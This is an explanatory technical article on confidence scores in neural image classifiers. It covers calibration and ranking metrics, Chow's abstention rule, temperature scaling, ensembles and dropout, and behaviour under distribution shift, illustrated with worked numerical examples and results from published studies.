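# Confidence estimates in neural image classifiers: why they mislead, how they have been improved, and how they decide when a model abstains

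## What a confidence score is and what it is asked to do

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as handwritten digits, animals or diseases visible on a scan. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are large formulas whose numerical weights come from training on labelled examples. With each answer, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1. Most users read this number as the network's confidence, so they take 0.95 for "cat" to mean a 95% chance that the picture shows a cat. A confidence score is any number that accompanies a prediction and should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right.

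People want such scores because classifiers make mistakes and give no other sign of them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A car whose camera network has a low score for an obstacle should rely more on its other sensors, and a diagnostic system with a low score should pass the patient to a doctor. Three properties of the score matter here, and a score can do well on one and badly on another. They are whether the score matches the rate of correct answers, whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and whether a rule that withholds every answer below some threshold withholds the answers it should.

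### From pixels to a softmax score

The network passes the pixel values through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Its last layer produces one raw number for each class, a logit, which can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

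The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the softmax score, also known as the maximum class probability.

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax exponentiates them to get 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, then divides each by their sum, 64.7, to give 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "cat" with a softmax score of 0.84. Doubling all three logits to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the prediction and the order of the classes unchanged but raises the score to 0.98. Halving the original logits lowers it to 0.63. If someone doubled the logits for every image, the classifier would make the same mistakes with higher confidence. The scale of the logits therefore affects the confidence score without affecting accuracy.

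In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note that people often treat softmax outputs as probabilities because they are positive and sum to 1. A somewhat better reason is that networks are usually trained to minimise the log loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Guo and colleagues point out that the expected value of this loss is lowest only when the outputs equal the true class probabilities. But that expected value is an average over all possible images, and real training uses a finite set. Once a network classifies almost all of that set correctly, it can lower the loss further just by raising its confidence.

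Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and got an average softmax score of 91%. The average was 86% on real digits that the network misread. They attributed the high scores partly to the exponential in softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in the output. The same experiments also showed that wrong answers tended to score lower than right ones, so the score was informative even though it was misleading when read as a probability.

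### Calibration

Calibration concerns the face value. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence score. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

If 100 predictions each have a confidence score of 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. This expectation applies to the group, so one right or wrong answer does not show that 0.8 was the wrong score for that prediction.

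In a real test set hardly any two images share exactly the same score, so the probability in the definition has to come from groups of similar scores. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ it compares the share of correct answers with the average score, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of images in the bin:

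$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that 100 images score 0.82 and the classifier gets 92 of them right, while another 100 score 0.88 and it gets 78 right. With ten bins, all 200 images fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and ECE is 0.10, although the classifier is the same. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows more generally, for a version of the measure that squares the gaps, that zero error over bins is a weaker condition than zero error at every score.

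Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin in which every score is 0.8. If the bin holds ten images, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average by chance, and ECE counts that difference as miscalibration. With a thousand images in the bin, the difference shrinks to about 0.01. Using more bins therefore gives finer detail but more noise, a trade-off that *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures by varying the number of images and bins. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test images. Even then, the bound on the total bias falls only as the inverse of that cube root, so halving the bound takes eight times as many images. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023),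 a survey, lists adaptive and smoothed versions of ECE as remedies, and *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the histogram with a separately trained classification algorithm. ECE can still be useful, but small differences between two published values mean little unless both were computed with the same bins and on test sets of similar size.

### Ranking

Ranking ignores the face value and asks only whether correct predictions score higher than errors. Let a test set contain $n_c$ correct predictions with scores $s_i$ and $n_e$ errors with scores $t_j$. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of correct predictions that a threshold keeps against the share of errors that it keeps, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area has a simpler reading, which Hendrycks and Gimpel use: it is the probability that a randomly chosen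 correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. Counting ties as half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c n_e} \sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \sum_{j=1}^{n_e} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j] \Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score that carries no information gets 50%.

FPR-95 takes one point from the same curve. Set the threshold $\tau_{95}$ so that it keeps 95% of the correct predictions, then count the errors that it lets through:

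$$\text{FPR-95} = \frac{1}{n_e} \sum_{j=1}^{n_e} \mathbf{1}[t_j \ge \tau_{95}]$$

FPR-95 can be worrying even when AUROC is excellent. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) tested the plain softmax score of a small network on MNIST and found an AUROC of 97.1% and an FPR-95 of 14.9%, which means that a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 14.9% of the errors.

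AUPR-Error treats the errors as the thing to find. For a threshold $\tau$, precision is the share of errors among all predictions that score below $\tau$, and recall is the share of all errors that score below it. Raising $\tau$ step by step through the observed scores gives a series of pairs, and the area under the curve is approximately

$$\text{AUPR-Error} = \sum_{t} \bigl(\mathrm{recall}_t - \mathrm{recall}_{t-1}\bigr)\,\mathrm{precision}_t$$

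A random ranking gets an AUPR-Error about equal to the classifier's error rate, so the score can't be interpreted without that rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel report 48% on MNIST and 62% on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Their networks were wrong on 1.7% of the MNIST test images and 20.7% of the CIFAR-100 ones, so the higher score on CIFAR-100 doesn't show that the ranking there is better. AUROC gives the opposite order, with 97% on MNIST and 87% on CIFAR-100. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that AUPR-Error is typically highest early in training, when the classifier still makes many easy errors.

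They also object more broadly that all these ranking measures treat the classifier's errors as fixed, even though many methods for producing confidence scores change how the classifier trains. A method could therefore raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to spot.

### Coverage, selective risk and the area under their curve

A classifier that may abstain answers when its score reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise withholds the prediction. Write $e_i = 1$ if prediction $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $s_i$ now stand for the score of any prediction, right or wrong. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those images:

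$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau], \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots error rate against coverage, the share of images answered, for a CIFAR-100 network that uses its softmax score as its confidence score. When the network answers all 10,000 test images, its error rate is about 29%. When it answers only the half with the highest scores, its error rate is about 6%. A perfect ranking would reach zero errors at about 71% coverage, because it would leave out only the images the network gets wrong.

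To compare whole curves they take the area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, where lower is better. Sort the images from the highest score to the lowest, and let $e_{(i)}$ mark whether the $i$-th in that order is an error. Then

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{(i)}\left(\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

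The right-hand form shows how much an error at each position adds to AURC. In a set of 100 images, an error with the highest score adds 0.052 and an error with the lowest score adds 0.0001, so confident mistakes dominate the total. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derive a reweighted form of this kind for the whole population of images.

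Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because at full coverage the classifier must also answer the images it gets wrong. For an error rate $r$ the minimum is about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which is 0.048 in the CIFAR-100 example. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to isolate the quality of the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues prefer to keep it because they want one number that also falls when the classifier makes fewer mistakes. They criticise AUROC for ignoring accuracy, and subtracting the minimum brings back that problem. In 2022 they wrote that no field used AURC as its main measure; two years later Zhou and colleagues called it the foremost metric for classifiers that abstain.

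### Two classifiers, each right on 80 images of 100

Calibration and ranking are logically independent, as an invented example shows. Two classifiers each label the same 100 images and get 80 right. The first, Flat, gives every prediction a score of 0.80. The second, Split, gives 0.99 to each of its 80 correct answers and 0.97 to each of its 20 errors.

| Measure | Flat | Split |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.186 |
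| AUROC | 50% | 100% |
| FPR-95 | 100% | 0% |
| AUPR-Error | 20% | 100% |
| AURC | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Flat is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstaining, since any threshold keeps all of its answers or none. Split has an average score of $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.97 = 0.986$ and an accuracy of 0.80, so its ECE is 0.186 when all its answers fall into one bin. With fifty bins, the two scores fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.202. Yet a threshold of 0.98 removes all of Split's errors and keeps all of its correct answers.

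This holds in general because applying a strictly increasing function to a set of scores preserves their order. AUROC, FPR-95, AUPR-Error and AURC therefore stay the same, while ECE can change to almost any value. A table that mapped 0.99 to 1 and 0.97 to 0 would calibrate Split perfectly. No such table could improve Flat's ranking, because its scores do not distinguish one image from another. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) mathematically breaks down how far real classifiers fall short of the ideal accuracy-coverage curve, and also concludes that calibration alone cannot repair ranking errors.

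Flat's number still gives a correct estimate of how many of the next hundred answers will be wrong, which is useful to someone deciding whether to use the classifier on a whole collection of images. Some measures, including the log loss and the Brier score, reward both properties at once. The Brier score is the squared difference between the output probabilities and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). Jaeger and colleagues object to such measures when the task needs only one of the two properties, because a change in the total does not show which property changed.

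### Chow's rule

The standard answer to when a classifier should abstain is older than deep learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read print spoiled by worn type and electrical noise. He assigned costs to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected cost. Highleyman (1962) credits him with the general solution, and Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

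With constant costs the derivation takes two lines. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost $c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If the best answer for a given image has probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average and abstaining costs $c$. Answering is the cheaper choice when $1 - p \le c$, that is, when

$$p \ge 1 - c$$

If a doctor's second look costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, then $c = 0.1$, and the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

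The $p$ in this rule is the real probability of being right, but in practice people use the softmax score instead. Suppose the network outputs 0.95 for a certain kind of image and is right on 80% of them. The score is above the threshold, so the network answers. Over 1,000 such images, a score of 0.95 implies 50 errors, but the network makes 200, for a cost of 200. Abstaining on all of them would have cost 100. In general, if the true rate $q$ is below $1-c$ and the score is above it, answering costs $(1-q)-c$ more per image than abstaining, which is 0.10 here. Scores that are too low also raise the cost. If a network outputs 0.85 for images it gets right 97% of the time, it sends them to the doctor at 0.10 each, when answering would have cost an average of 0.03.

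Under the rule with $c = 0.1$, Flat abstains on all 100 images because its score of 0.80 is below 0.9, for a total penalty of 10. Split answers on every image because both of its scores are above 0.9. Its errors give a total penalty of 20, twice Flat's, even though its ranking is perfect. With a threshold of 0.98, Split would abstain on just the 20 images it would have got wrong, and its penalty would fall to 2.

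So the rule needs a ranking good enough to separate the cases and a threshold in the right place, but not accurate probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows this for two classes with $c = 0.2$. Once the probability of a class is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration matters at the threshold, but an estimated score is not guaranteed to be calibrated even there. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against using Chow's rule unmodified when the scores come from data and are therefore inexact.

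The other option is to ignore the score's face value and choose the threshold on labelled images kept out of training, so that, for example, at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this only requires the scores to rank answers well. The user also doesn't have to set numerical penalties, which Geifman and El-Yaniv think is hopeless in some settings, such as deciding the penalty for switching off a car's autopilot. Their method adds a statistical guarantee to this kind of threshold. The threshold may fail under distribution shift, when later images differ from those used to set it. When Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds on CIFAR-100 for an error rate of 15%, the error rate stayed within that limit on new images from the same source but began to exceed it once they corrupted the images.

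## Overconfidence, rescaling and shifted data, 2005 to 2019

### Small networks in 2005

In 2005 neural networks had a good reputation for calibration. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared the probabilities produced by different kinds of classifier. Naive Bayes, which treats input features as independent of one another, pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Neural networks did not have this bias and gave well calibrated probabilities, as did bagged trees, which average many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. An abstract with the same title, presented by Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) at a meteorological meeting that January, indicates the scale of the work: seven learning algorithms, seven test problems and 2,000 models on each problem.

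They also tried two ways of correcting bad probabilities after training. Platt scaling takes a classifier's raw output $z$ and computes $1/(1+e^{-(az+b)})$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted on labelled data. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities, although boosted trees and support vector machines had been poorly calibrated beforehand. Neither correction adds information about individual cases, so these models must already have separated the classes well. In tutorial slides on calibration, Flach describes a classifier as underconfident when it separates the classes better than its scores suggest.

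These were small networks trained on two-class problems, and for about a decade few people had reason to doubt that the result held for larger networks.

### Detecting errors with the softmax score

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the softmax score alone separated the test images a trained classifier got right from those it got wrong. They used a network with three layers of 256 units for handwritten digits. For photographs, they used a 40-layer residual network, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's input past it.

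On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network misclassified 5.0% of the test images. The AUROC was 93%, between the figures for digits and CIFAR-100, and all three were far above chance in a statistical test. Even so, wrong answers had an average confidence score of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100.

Hendrycks and Gimpel took these averages as a sign that the score is a misleading measure of confidence. The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can also give its errors high scores. The invented classifier Flat, for example, gives all its errors 0.80. Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on images from outside the training classes are stronger evidence. The CIFAR-100 network gave random noise an average score of 77%, higher than its average on the photographs it misclassified. The digit network gave letters from printed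 typefaces an average of 92%.

Even so, ordinary test images tended to score higher than foreign ones. The AUROC was 85% for separating digits from typeface letters and 95% for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. The weakest result was for text, where a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles had an average score of 93% on weblogs and an AUROC of only 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data, which makes the two sources hard to tell apart.

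They offered the softmax score as a baseline for others to beat. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

### How networks became overconfident

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer networks lacked the good calibration reported in 2005. They trained networks on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 kinds of car, on house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN), on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used four collections of documents. The ECE, calculated with 15 bins, was typically between 4% and 10%.

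"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) tested LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100. LeNet misclassified 44.9% of the test images and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. The ResNet misclassified only 27.8%, but its ECE was 16.53%, mostly because its confidence scores were too high. If they were too high in every bin, they averaged about 89%, while the network was right 72% of the time.

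To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues varied one feature of the network at a time. To test depth, they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that the layer slides across the image. To test width, they kept the ResNet at 14 layers and added filters to each layer. ECE on CIFAR-100 rose substantially in both tests, although even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

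Batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range during training, had made very deep networks practical. When Guo and colleagues added it to a six-layer network, accuracy improved slightly but calibration got worse, whether training changed the network in large steps or small ones.

The test of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is the most informative of the four. Guo and colleagues trained the 110-layer ResNet with different amounts of weight decay and found that calibration kept improving well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy alone will stop too early for calibration. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years. Guo and colleagues claim only that the four features are associated with miscalibration, not that any of them causes it.

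In their explanation, a network can keep lowering its log loss by raising its confidence on images it already classifies correctly. Raising a score from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss on that image from 0.010 to 0.001. Once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, almost no errors remain to penalize higher confidence. But it still misclassifies some new images. If its probability for the true class of one of these falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss on that image rises from 4.6 to 6.9, which cancels the gain on about 250 correct images.

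Guo and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They reduced the learning rate at the 250th pass through the training set, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped at once. The test log loss then climbed again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse even as its choice of class improved. Stopping early would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier. The result for weight decay fits this account, since a penalty on large weights also limits the size of the logits.

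All of this evidence comes from the networks of 2017 and earlier, and it need not hold for later architectures.

### Temperature scaling

Training had inflated the logits, so Guo and colleagues tried dividing them all by one number. Temperature scaling replaces the softmax score with

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T > 0$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the score as it was. Higher temperatures lower it, towards $1/K$ in the limit, and temperatures near 0 push it towards 1. The class with the largest logit stays the same at every temperature, so accuracy does not change. Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup change the training itself, but temperature scaling works on a finished network.

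To fit $T$, the developer sets aside labelled images that the network did not train on, freezes the network's weights, and looks for the temperature with the lowest log loss on those images. In terms of $1/T$ this loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues report that it takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that the best temperature must meet:

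$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k q_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}$$

The left side is the sum of the true classes' logits, and the right side is the sum of all classes' logits, each weighted by its softened probability $q_{i,k}$. An overconfident network puts too much weight on its largest logits, which makes the right side too large. Raising $T$ reduces it.

In an invented example, a two-class network outputs a logit of 4 for the class it predicts and 0 for the other on each of 100 held-out images. Its softmax score is always 0.982, but it is right on only 80 images. The log loss is lowest when the score equals 0.80, which requires $4/T = \ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, so $T = 2.89$. The average log loss falls from 0.82 to 0.50. The condition above holds, because the average logit of the true classes and the weighted sum are both $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. The same temperature applies to every later image, whatever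 it shows. The score for an image with logits 6 and 0 drops from 0.998 to 0.89, and the score for one with logits 2 and 0 drops from 0.88 to 0.67.

One number turned out to be enough for most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested.

| Images | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.5% | 10.37% | 1.18% |
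| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| Birds | ResNet, 50 layers | 22.5% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Cars | ResNet, 50 layers | 14.3% | 4.30% | 2.35% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.48% | 1.86% |

More flexible corrections generally did no better. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones, which takes 10,100 fitted numbers for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 held-out images, it raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers were nearly equal, so it was effectively the same as using a single temperature. Histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with the accuracy observed there, can change which class scores highest. It reduced the same ResNet's ECE to 2.66% but raised its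 error rate from 27.8% to 34.8%.

Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling beat every other method on images, but their figures include a few exceptions. Histogram binning gave a lower ECE on the cars (1.74%) and for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 (0.58%). Most such differences are a fraction of a percentage point, too small to matter given how ECE depends on bins and sample size. Because ECE is an average, it can also be low when one bin is badly calibrated. For the cars, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was still 20% after temperature scaling, down from 42%, although Guo and colleagues warn that this worst-case figure is unreliable on small test sets.

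Temperature scaling improves the ranking of images by confidence much less than it improves calibration. With two classes, the score depends only on the gap between the two logits, so changing the temperature keeps all images in the same order. With three or more, the order can change. For example, an image with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a softmax score of 0.73, and one with logits 1.8, 0 and 0 has a score of 0.75. At a temperature of 2 the scores are 0.62 and 0.55, so the first image now ranks higher. The first image has one close competing class, while the second has two more distant ones, which gain more weight at the higher temperature. The fitting procedure chooses $T$ to minimize the log loss over the whole set, so it does not ensure that such swaps move errors down the ranking.

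The method remained the standard. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still used it as the main benchmark and listed a version with a separate temperature for each class among the methods derived from it.

### Averaging several predictions

A single temperature cannot separate justified high scores from those that are accidents of training. Two methods from the same years were designed to separate them by collecting several predictions for each image.

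Gal and Ghahramani (2015) introduced Monte Carlo dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They argued that a high softmax score can come from extrapolating a single fitted function into regions without data. Many other functions would fit the training data equally well but give different answers in those regions. A Bayesian method would average over all of these functions, weighting each by how plausible the data make it, but the exact calculation is infeasible for a neural network.

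Their substitute uses dropout, a common training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and proceed as follows:

1. Train the network with dropout before every layer of weights.
2. For a new image, draw a random set of units to switch off and compute the class probabilities.
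3. Repeat this $S$ times, with a fresh random set each time.
4. Average the $S$ sets of probabilities, predict the class with the highest average, and use that average as the confidence score.

Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximation to a particular Bayesian model, the deep Gaussian process. Each random pass, made with dropout left on, is then a draw from a distribution over possible networks. The method works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout in this way. In an experiment on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii, the ordinary network confidently predicted an absurd value for a date far beyond the training data. The average over random passes was also absurd, but the passes disagreed widely, which would warn a user not to rely on it.

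Deep ensembles get their variety by training several networks. The recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) is to start $M$ networks from different random weights, train each on the full training set in a different random order, and average their class probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

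Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest an ensemble of $M = 5$ networks. Each network minimises the log loss or a similar measure, such as the Brier score. An optional step adds slightly altered copies of the training images, with each pixel changed by up to 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss. This helped on the digits, but on SVHN the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. They also tried giving each network its own random resample of the data, as bagged trees do, and got worse results. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and neural networks do better with more data.

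Averaging lowers confidence selectively. The top average probability can never exceed the average of the members' own top probabilities:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}$$

An ensemble's score equals the average of its members' top scores when all members favour the same class. If five networks all label an image "cat" with a score of 0.98, the ensemble's score is also 0.98. Suppose that on another image, three networks give "cat" 0.95 and two give "dog" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05. The ensemble still answers "cat", but its score drops to 0.59. Temperature scaling a single network would have given the two images similar scores, since each network was nearly as sure about the second as about the first. An ensemble can therefore usefully change how images rank by confidence, provided that its members disagree more often on the images they get wrong. Averaging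 does not help if they all make the same mistake with high confidence.

On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for an ensemble of five and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten. Log loss fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then 0.789, so five networks gave nearly nine tenths of the improvement from ten. These figures do not isolate calibration, because log loss also falls when a classifier makes fewer mistakes. In a test closer to abstention, they trained on digits, added letters from typefaces to the test set, and measured accuracy above each confidence threshold. The ensemble made far fewer errors at high thresholds than Monte Carlo dropout, which still made many. Ensembles also had better accuracy, log loss and Brier scores than dropout on both digits and house numbers when the two methods averaged the same number of predictions.

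Compared with a single network, an ensemble of five needs five times the training, five times the storage and five times the computation for every image. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network but has to run it once for each random pass.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) make Gal and Ghahramani's worry about regions without data mathematically exact for ReLU networks, the most common type. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves that these networks become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem covers networks that combine ReLUs with weighted sums, convolutions, shortcut connections and the usual pooling operations, which includes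 most image classifiers of the time.

The proof has three steps. A network of this kind divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant. Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ run along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back to it later, and because their number is finite, it must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the region's weights for that class and $a_k$ is the constant. If $k^*$ is the class for which $v_k \cdot x$ is largest, its softmax score is

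$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} e^{-\alpha (v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x \,-\, (a_{k^*} - a_l)}}$$

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so the score goes to 1.

The theorem has three conditions. First, no two classes may have identical weights $v_k$ in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider such identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. Second, the direction $x$ must not produce an exact tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$, which excludes only a negligible set of directions. Finally, the inputs must have no upper limit.

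Temperature scaling cannot prevent the effect. Suppose two classes have a logit gap of $0.5\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the score is 0.62, and at $\alpha = 20$ it is 0.99995. A temperature of 3 divides the gap by three, so the score reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 60$ instead. Rejecting low scores does not help either, because these inputs have the highest scores. The problem is specific to the architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, an older type whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the training data.

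The third condition matters most for images, since pixel values have a fixed range and the theorem does not directly apply within it. Hein and colleagues tested how far this protects real networks. They generated images of random noise and found the smallest factor by which each had to be multiplied to bring the softmax score to 99.9%. For a typical noise image, the factor was 1.5 on a digit network, 8.1 on a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 on a house-number network. Most of the multiplied images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so they then forced the values back into it. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still scored above 95% on every ordinary network they tried, so limiting pixel values did not prevent high confidence on noise.

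A partial remedy was to train the network on noise as well as photographs. Half of each training batch was noise images, and a search altered the pixels of each one to find a nearby version with the highest confidence. The network was then trained to spread its probability evenly across the classes for that version. For CIFAR-10, the average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and the error rate on real photographs did not rise. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show things the network was not trained to recognize, its average confidence was 76.4%, the same as without the special training.

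### Corrupted images

Most images that a classifier receives in use show familiar kinds of objects, but are blurred, badly lit or taken with a different camera. Guo and colleagues state that the method for fitting temperature scaling assumes training, held-out and later images all come from the same source. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when the later images come from a different source.

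They started with digits, which they rotated or shifted sideways. For photographs, they used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, at five levels of severity, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. Because the true labels stayed the same, they could measure accuracy and ECE on each version. The methods they compared included the plain softmax score, temperature scaling fitted on clean images, Monte Carlo dropout, and ensembles of ten networks.

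The table gives the ECE for the corrupted versions, with the 25th percentile in the first column of numbers and the 75th percentile in the last.

| Images | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax score | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
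| ImageNet | Softmax score | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

With mild corruption, temperature scaling kept ECE low, and in the easiest quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions it did slightly better than the ensemble. Its ECE rose steeply with severity, but it still did better than the plain softmax score on these photographs, even though the temperature had been fitted on clean images. However, on a dataset of clicks on online advertisements, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input values at random, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction.

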